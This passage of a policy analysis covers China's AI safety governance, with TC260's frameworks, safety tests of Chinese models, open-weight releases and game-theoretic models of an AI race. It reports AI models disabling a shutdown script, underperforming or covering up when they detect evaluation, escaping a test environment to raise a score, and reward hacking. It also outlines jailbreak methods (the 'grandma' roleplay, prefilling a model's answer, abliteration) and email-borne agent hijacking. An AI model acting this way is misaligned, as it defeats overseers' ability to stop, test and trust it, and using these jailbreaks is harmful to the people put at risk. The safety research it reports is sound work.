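The committee TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 to promote consensus on AI risks among governments, companies and researchers. The framework included China's first official scenario of humans losing control of AI. TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control.

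Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, added the possibility that AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before beginning to seek power. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governance principle. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, highlights two other changes: a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them by severity.

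Version 3.0 keeps the loss-of-control scenario but adds behaviour that companies and testers have already reported. TC260 now lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" as a safety risk of the models themselves, alongside defects such as making things up. This includes getting around safeguards, acquiring permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding capabilities and refusing users' instructions.

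A box in the text gives three examples. One is the model that disabled its own shutdown script. Another model noticed it was being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or covered up what it had done to get a better result. A third broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt AI and makes safety tests less reliable. It doesn't name the companies involved.

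TC260 raises self-improvement in the preface, asking whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control. The new version also has a ten-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, including robots that injure people and agents that start a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task. The document also counts foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, because *anquan* is such a broad word.

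Xi Jinping backs the framework. In a July 2026 speech quoted by MIRI, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 repeated the list almost word for word.

Even so, the framework creates no legal duty, so a developer could ignore its passage on deception without breaking any rule. The release notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), describes the framework's purpose as building consensus and improving the ability to prevent risks.

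A duty could still develop in stages. TC260 writes national standards to carry out the framework, and regulators can then use a standard to decide which companies may launch products, as they do with chatbots. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group for this purpose, led by Zhou Bowen, a co-author of the 45° law. Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

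So far the standards have lagged behind the framework. When China finished its first national standards on AI security in 2025, AI Safety in China found that they dealt with current harms more than emerging frontier risks. The six priorities that TC260 set for 2026 include agents, guardrails and human-like chatbots, but none is specifically about catastrophic risk. In the spring of 2026, the committee had not yet updated its overall plan for standards, which it wrote to implement version 1.0 of the framework.

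Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on 央广网, the website of China's national radio. In the same article, Li Yangchun, of a cyberspace research institute, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang's list suggests that, for several important risks, there is not yet a routine test for regulators to check.

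### China among 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report tried to measure how ready governments are for frontier AI. It examined 24 countries, including China and the United States, along six dimensions:

1. institutions and organisation
2. technical safety and evaluation
3. verification and compliance
4. risk monitoring, early warning and response
5. accountability, including for agents and open models
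6. international coordination and capacity building

The dimensions contain 22 indicators, which the researchers broke down into 130 yes-or-no questions. They gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades count as "relatively stable arrangements".

World Internet Conference researchers found that countries did best on institutions. About two thirds had stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, and about as many had them for spotting and monitoring risks. Countries did worse at acting on what they find. Only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing information about risks across borders or holding joint exercises. They were weakest at controlling how systems are deployed. The researchers give no overall scores or rankings, but they found that upper-middle-income countries,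 the group that includes China, most need to improve on accountability and international coordination.

The grades depend on what governments publish. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive government may be better prepared than it looks. For some questions, the researchers required records of enforcement, which makes it harder to score well with unenforced rules. But a high grade can still be weak evidence of how well a country manages frontier risks. For example, a country could earn the second-highest grade for its laws with one rule on AI-generated content and one investigation of a chatbot. China's filing system likewise counts as evidence of control over deployment, although the system tests mainly for bad content.

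The sample is also small and uneven. It includes 13 high-income countries but only three low- or lower-middle-income ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same European Union law. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026, two weeks before TC260 released Framework 3.0. They also left out military AI.

Chinese institutions led this assessment. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and China Daily lists its founders as Alibaba, Tencent, a Chinese laboratory, two Chinese internet bodies and the GSMA, an international association of mobile operators. Everyone in the writing group came from the conference or from Chinese institutions, including Zeng's. Foreign experts contributed, but so did Chinese companies subject to China's rules. These ties are a reason to be cautious about any result that favours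 China. They matter less for the general finding that countries are better at writing rules than at checking systems, because the researchers published their criteria and anyone can repeat the assessment.

### How well do the rules fit the risks?

China's rules work best on harmful content in consumer services, which is where the Hangzhou company encountered them. The tests have numerical pass marks, a regulator can block the launch, and penalties increase if the company does nothing.

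China's AI rules are much weaker on models that companies use internally. If a model broke out of its test environment and into outside systems before its public release, the generative AI measures would not apply, though ordinary cybersecurity law would cover the break-in. The measures also would not apply to AI self-improvement inside a company.

Ethics reviews may eventually fill part of this gap. In 2026 China began a pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI, initially in provinces with national AI pilot zones. The mathematician Zeng Tieyong said in China Daily that the programme was meant to establish which research and products the state encourages and which it prohibits. But he mentioned invasions of privacy, financial risks and unclear responsibility for algorithms as harms, and did not mention loss of control.

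Open-weight models are another gap. Chinese rules focus on companies that provide services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models, according to a 2025 article in the journal Science summarised by AI Safety in China. Its authors include legal scholars who drafted two proposed AI laws, as well as employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They defend the exemption as good for innovation but want "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, point out that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre that would sort models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread.

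China's binding rules cover catastrophic risk least. The chatbot standard's list of 31 risks omits loss of control, and the documents that do discuss it are advisory. A comprehensive law could change this. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined a new version of its model law that would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises, including those that start with loss of control. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. But nobody has announced a date for such a law, and scholars' drafts have no official standing.

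These priorities have a reasonable defence. Fraud, false information and failures in important systems are already hurting people, while the World Internet Conference report acknowledges that the possible triggers of a catastrophe are poorly understood. CAICT gave AGI-related loss of control a fairly low priority for a similar reason. Regulators can also test for bad content far more reliably than for a hidden tendency to deceive. The Carnegie Endowment says the science of measuring AI safety is still immature everywhere, and a compulsory test that doesn't work could be worse than none, because a company could pass it and claim to be safe.

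The chatbot rules have also given officials practice in examining models before release, and companies have set up teams to deal with regulators and incidents. AI Safety in China argues that the emergency guidelines provide similar practice, since their procedures could later be used for more dangerous incidents.

Agile governance relies on learning by doing, which works only when mistakes can be corrected. A developer can retrain a chatbot the day after it insults a national hero, but if a system escapes human control, regulators may not get a chance to revise the rule. Agile governance is therefore much better suited to the harms that China already regulates than to loss of control, the risk that Xue finds most concerning.

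China could improve its oversight of AI without creating a new institution. The CAC could require developers to test their models for cyberattacks, deception and self-copying as part of the filing process, and to submit the results along with their answers about socialist values. But it would have to change the scope of the 2023 measures to cover models used only inside the company.

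## How safe are Chinese AI models and companies in practice?

Because China's binding rules barely cover catastrophic risk, much depends on what companies do voluntarily. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that the rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and prompt reporting to the government. Many Chinese companies have promised to manage severe risks, but few have published plans for doing so. The newest Chinese models refuse openly harmful requests much more reliably than some leading models did in 2025, but users can still easily bypass their safeguards.

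### Promises without published plans

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they would not tolerate. Zhipu, now usually called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a very similar pledge that December. They promised to red-team for severe threats, be open about what their frontier models could do, and set up internal structures to keep those models secure. In July 2025 CnAISDA presented a second version, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out that DeepSeek had signed the first version but was absent from the second.

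These promises have led to little that outsiders can check. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the powerful model it released in June 2026.

But publishing a framework doesn't make a company safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described open research problems. Chinese companies are behind on disclosure,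 but publishing similar frameworks might not have constrained them much.

DeepSeek's absence from the second pledge is also weak evidence about its conduct. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping its agents from cheating to earn rewards, a frontier risk. The same issue reported a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The word *anquan* is so broad that a department with that name could spend most of its time on banned content.

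The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades whole companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, while Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Two other American companies, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, also got a D.

### What Chinese testers have found

The most detailed Chinese safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers seven areas:

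- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that conducts AI research without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework sets procedures for developers based on the yellow and red lines of the 45° law. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict access. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

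The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found none in the red zone. No model crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks too. AI Frontiers called the work a significant step forward because Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to such risks. But the framework does not bind any other company, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

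Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives each model a risk index that combines its capability in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards work. The platform's first report, in late 2025, found that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Shanghai company MiniMax spiked early and then fell in some areas.

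In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in its August update that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Risk could have risen while safeguards improved if capabilities grew faster than the safeguards did. The platform also covers American models, so the rise is not evidence against Chinese companies in particular.

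CAICT, the government think tank, ranks AGI risk low but has still been critical of Chinese models. In July 2025 it assessed the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu when used for coding. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", ChinAI reports. CAICT also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

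Other CAICT results are hard to use because CAICT doesn't name the models, so buyers can't tell which ones to avoid. It reported, for example, that attempts to elicit harmful content from one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had become far more successful, with harmful output rising by 200%. When CAICT did name a model, foreign safety researchers would not always recognise the problem it found as a safety problem. In tests with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes tested in DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive" categories.

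CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in the summer of 2026. It planned to publicise the results and give out certificates. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect a bad result can choose not to take part.

### The China Media Project's charge

In late 2025 the China Media Project asked why China, with so many AI rules, was behind on basic safety. Its staff had got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. They used the "grandma" jailbreak, in which the user asks the chatbot to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story. People had used it on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. When the testers tried just one of the prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed their accounts.

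This was a demonstration on two chatbots and did not measure how often the trick worked. Tests from the same period by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, measured compliance rates and support the charge against DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI concluded that the shortcomings could put users and American national security at risk.

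But the China Media Project offers weaker evidence about Chinese companies as a group. It cites a figure from the company's own technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Since Alibaba is Chinese too, the figure suggests that DeepSeek had put less work into safeguards than its Chinese and American rivals.

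China's launch tests focus on political and social harms, while the China Media Project asked about weapons, in English. A company can therefore pass the official tests and still fail the China Media Project's. This doesn't excuse the failure, but it supports the broader argument that the number of Chinese rules is a poor measure of how safe Chinese models are.

### Have newer models changed the result?

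Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks to find the most effective one. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of the requests even with that jailbreak, which often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an agent reading it will do something its user never asked for. None of the 31 published attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American closed models.

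GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker when the purpose of a request was less obvious. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. In tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

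The results differ mainly because the testers asked in different ways. GLM-5.2 apparently detects a bad purpose when the user states it, but a sensible criminal would leave that out. Building an attack is also an ordinary part of security research, so refusing every such task would hurt defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of such work.

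Chinese models are less capable attackers than the best American ones, which partly makes up for their weaker safeguards. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests:

- **Building attacks.** The testers gave each model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to take full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.
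- **Attacking a network.** The testers built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Kimi K3 nonetheless completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. But many organisations have poor security, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A weaker model that never refuses can help a criminal more than a stronger one that usually refuses.

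The newest evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the first few lines of its answer for it, using the same text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. A language model works by continuing text, so once its answer begins as if it had agreed, it is more likely to keep helping than to refuse.

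Kimi K3.1 Pro will therefore almost certainly refuse a direct request for help with a weapon. But it will almost certainly help a user who knows the trick, so it still fails the kind of test that the China Media Project set a year earlier.

### Who tests whom?

CAISI tested Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use on its website. For the safeguard tests, it reached the American models through commercial services with the companies' filters on. Running the downloaded model is a realistic test of the danger GLM-5.2 poses, because criminals can download it too. It is a less fair test of how well Z.ai protects its own service, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results.

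The capability tests had the opposite imbalance, because CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards disabled so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Chinese testers are unlikely to get such versions from American companies, and foreign governments cannot download models that Chinese companies have not released. Published comparisons therefore provide little information about models in internal use, and some of the incidents that worry TC260 happened during internal use.

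The testers have national interests too. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and it counts Chinese censorship as a shortcoming alongside poor security. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes Chinese industry, which may be one reason it withholds the names of models that do badly. These interests don't make the results false. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably better at resisting hijacking than other open-weight models, which an agency trying to discredit Chinese AI could have left out. Because the weights are public, Chinese researchers can also repeat many of CAISI's tests.

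A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they detect a test, as in one of TC260's examples. If Kimi K3 had hidden some of its ability, the joint assessment would have underestimated it. A model could also refuse harmful requests because it detected signs of a test, and refuse less often in real use. Nearly all of these tests measure misuse, so even perfect scores would not rule out loss of control.

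### Why open weights matter

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world and puts global downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. K3.1 Pro is a better example than MiniMax's newer M4, released in early December, because Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it and outsiders have tested the result.

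One safety argument against publication is that Moonshot cannot update the safeguards on downloaded copies. The Next Web notes that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies could issue a fix to every user at once.

People who run a model themselves can also remove its refusals. One technique, called abliteration, finds the internal signal associated with refusing and suppresses it. CAISI did not try this on GLM-5.2, so the model may be easier to misuse than CAISI's results show. Writing the opening lines of the model's answer is even easier, because anyone who runs the model controls the text it continues.

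Moonshot made its K3.1 Pro model less skilled at hacking, since users can't unlock a skill the model lacks. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

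This is a better kind of safeguard for an open model, but the effect was small. K3.1 Pro scored nearly nine tenths as high as the unrestricted version and still beat its predecessor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which already had a good deal of hacking knowledge, and this is probably one reason the effect was small. Users could also train the missing skills back in, though this takes more effort and expertise than a jailbreak.

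Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It said it would not release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed American models set that frontier, so Moonshot could keep releasing models that were better at hacking as long as they stayed behind the American ones. Stelling and colleagues found similar language in several companies' frameworks and warned that measuring risk against competitors' models could weaken everyone's standards over time. This approach is particularly poor for open weights, because a model can be behind the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one anyone can download.

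In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave vetted security partners access during that time. Two weeks may be long enough to find some faults and repair the most urgent flaws in other people's software. But hospitals and small companies often take months to update their systems, and attackers will still have access to the weights long after that.

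The case for open weights also rests partly on safety. Outsiders can inspect a published model and test it without asking its developer, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Organisations with little money can use it to find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else checks. A company can run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send private data to anyone else. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) adds the political argument that closed models let a few companies and countries monopolise AI's benefits.

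Supporters of openness have a good recent example in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems able to stop one such attack could stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

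Both are probably right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, and most hospitals don't. So for cyberattacks, the balance depends on how quickly ordinary organisations can fix their systems. The case for publication is much weaker for biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a new disease as quickly as software can be patched. A developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data and still publish a model that is useful for nearly everything else.

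So far Beijing has not stopped a major release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from this that officials did not consider open publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government also gains from these releases, which have put Chinese technology into products around the world.

Cyberattacks may be changing China's calculation. In October 2026 it proposed controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict the export of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. But if officials did apply them to a model's weights, they would have to do so before publication, because an export ban cannot retrieve files already downloaded abroad.

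## Why does governance lag behind AI, and how does rivalry widen the gap?

China's proposed export controls are a national measure, but countries have also tried to deal with AI risk together. At the Capitol panel, Xue Lan listed the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, a United Nations scientific panel, and various regional and bilateral initiatives. But in I-AIIG's published transcript, he called these efforts "fragmented" and blamed uncertain risks, slow governance and geopolitics.

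Xue listed the reasons separately, but each makes the others worse. Uncertainty slows rule-making because officials who don't know what could go wrong can't tell what to prohibit. It also intensifies rivalry, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to give up an advantage. Fast progress adds to the uncertainty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI was advancing faster than the tests meant to measure it. Until there are rules, each country has to plan for a rival that can do as it likes.

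Rivalry in turn leaves less time to make rules and less information to base them on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would shorten the time for safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it, and promote secrecy. Companies are already becoming more secretive. A commentary from Fudan University reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. But companies also have commercial and legal reasons to hide their training data, so rivalry between countries is at most part of the explanation.

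### Where the pacing problem comes from

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the American law professor Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while the law was slowing down, with legislatures often deadlocked, regulators struggling to revise old rules and courts working slowly. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. China's generative AI measures, for example, don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

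In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls hearing people insist fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to it. He therefore recommends "soft law", such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, which people can write and revise quickly. Xue's agile governance responds to the same problem.

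Soft law often lacks a way to make anyone comply. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Successful programmes tend to be enforced indirectly. For example, leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Marchant acknowledges that this is harder when guidelines would cost companies money, as a guideline to stop training a profitable model would. Enforcement is harder still between rival countries, because neither needs the other's permission to continue training.

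The technology also leaves little time for experiment. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if a law takes 14 months to write, the largest data centre will be four times as powerful by the time the law takes effect.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster legislation would not solve the whole problem, because regulators can also act too early. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on it, so changing it is difficult and expensive.

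Open-weight models are an especially clear example, because the developer can withhold them only before publication, when nobody knows everything users will do with them. The British AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

Loss of control could be worse than the ordinary case Collingridge described, because the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself. But regulators usually have some evidence to act on before it is conclusive. They can learn what to test for from the experiments in which models resisted shutdown, even though those experiments don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

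### How long have governments taken?

The reactions to two American models show that the delay varies widely. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company said it could not release it to the public. Most dates for the later events come from ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 expert discussion.

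| Model | Response | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | China's draft rules on generative AI, April 2023 | 5 months |
| ChatGPT | China's final rules, July 2023 | 8 months |
| ChatGPT | First international AI safety summit, November 2023 | 11 months |
| ChatGPT | US-China government talks in Geneva, May 2024 | 17 months |
| Mythos | Trump and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI, May 2026 | 1 month |
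| Mythos | US executive order on voluntary testing before release, by June 2026 | 2 months |

China's binding rules came much sooner than its talks with the United States. The Chinese regulator could move quickly because it had censored the internet for years and already knew which content it wanted to prevent. Nobody has comparable experience of regulating deceptive AI. Governance therefore lags behind AI partly because regulators don't know what to require, and more efficient legislatures would only partly solve the problem.

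Governments reacted faster to Mythos but committed to less. One response was an agreement to talk, and the other was a request that companies give the government 30 days for voluntary checks before release. Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about two months after the Beijing summit and planned to publish its weights 11 days later, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

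### A race in which safety costs speed

Rivalry can also make developers less willing to take precautions they already know how to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

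A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second-best by *d*. The leader's safety level, *s*, is the probability that its AI works without disaster, and *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is more than *d* below the leader's, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will therefore stay behind as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than *d*/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough.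 With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With half as much enmity, it could choose 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and amounts of information. With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these results:

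| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Throughout the table, more enmity raises the risk, and so do more teams. But in a case outside the table, where capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

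More surprisingly, the model finds that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals has to compromise between speed and safety. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has more reason to cut precautions. Sharing information may still be worthwhile, because Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which the teams in the model cannot do. The result also covers only information about capabilities. Knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise could make it safer to keep one's own.

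The model assumes that there is a single prize and that safety always slows development. But some safety work makes a product more useful, and two countries can both benefit from ordinary AI, so the percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China. The model is most relevant to a contest for superintelligence, if the governments believe that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.

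### Two countries, with and without a shared disaster

A smaller example, with invented payoffs, shows how the fear of a common disaster changes the problem. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The last column adds a 20% chance of disaster if either country races. In a disaster, both countries get −20 instead of their normal payoffs.

| Choices | No disaster possible | Shared disaster possible |
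|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, −4 for the other |
| Both race | 3 each | −1.6 each |

Without the disaster, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country holds back, racing yields 10 instead of 6, and if the other races, it yields 3 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can put much trust in the other's promise of restraint, because the other would gain by breaking it.

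When the possible disaster is included, racing alone yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint. A country that expects the other to restrain should now restrain too. But if it expects the other to race, it should still race, because racing yields −1.6 and restraining alone yields −4. The problem has become one of assurance. With these numbers, each country prefers restraint if it thinks the other is at least 55% likely to restrain.

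The improvement depends on how dangerous the governments think racing is. If they put the chance of disaster below about 13%, racing alone is again worth more than 6, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Uncertainty about the risk therefore feeds rivalry. One government may believe the risk is 20% and sincerely want a deal, but the other will race whatever the first does if it believes the risk is 5%.

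*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that players would race however large the catastrophe was, because the shared loss cancels out when each player compares its options. In the example, the loss cancels out if the other country is already racing, because the 20% risk exists whether or not one joins in. Even if the loss from the disaster were 200 instead of 20, racing would still have a better payoff (−37.6) than restraining alone (−40). But the loss doesn't cancel out for a country whose rival is holding back, because its own decision to race would create the danger.

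The risk of disaster also doesn't cancel out if a second racer increases it. Each project could have its own accident, and competition might make both careless. If the second racer raised the risk from 20% to more than about 30%, restraint would be the better choice even if the other country was racing. So when a rival won't stop, a country's best choice depends largely on whether joining the race adds to the danger or only changes who might win.

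*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also supports the idea that the perceived risk matters. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. In the model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high. Moderating the pace becomes harder when firms can hide their capabilities. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance reduces risk because the teams in their model make one choice and never respond to each other, whereas restraint over a long period depends on noticing when a rival has moved ahead.

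### Is there a race at all?

All of this assumes that the two countries are racing or might start to. Xue told Sanders that the story of an AI race between the United States and China was "inaccurate". He said that disruptive innovation could bring companies from other countries to the front, and that the ultimate race was among companies worldwide to provide better products while minimising the risks to society.

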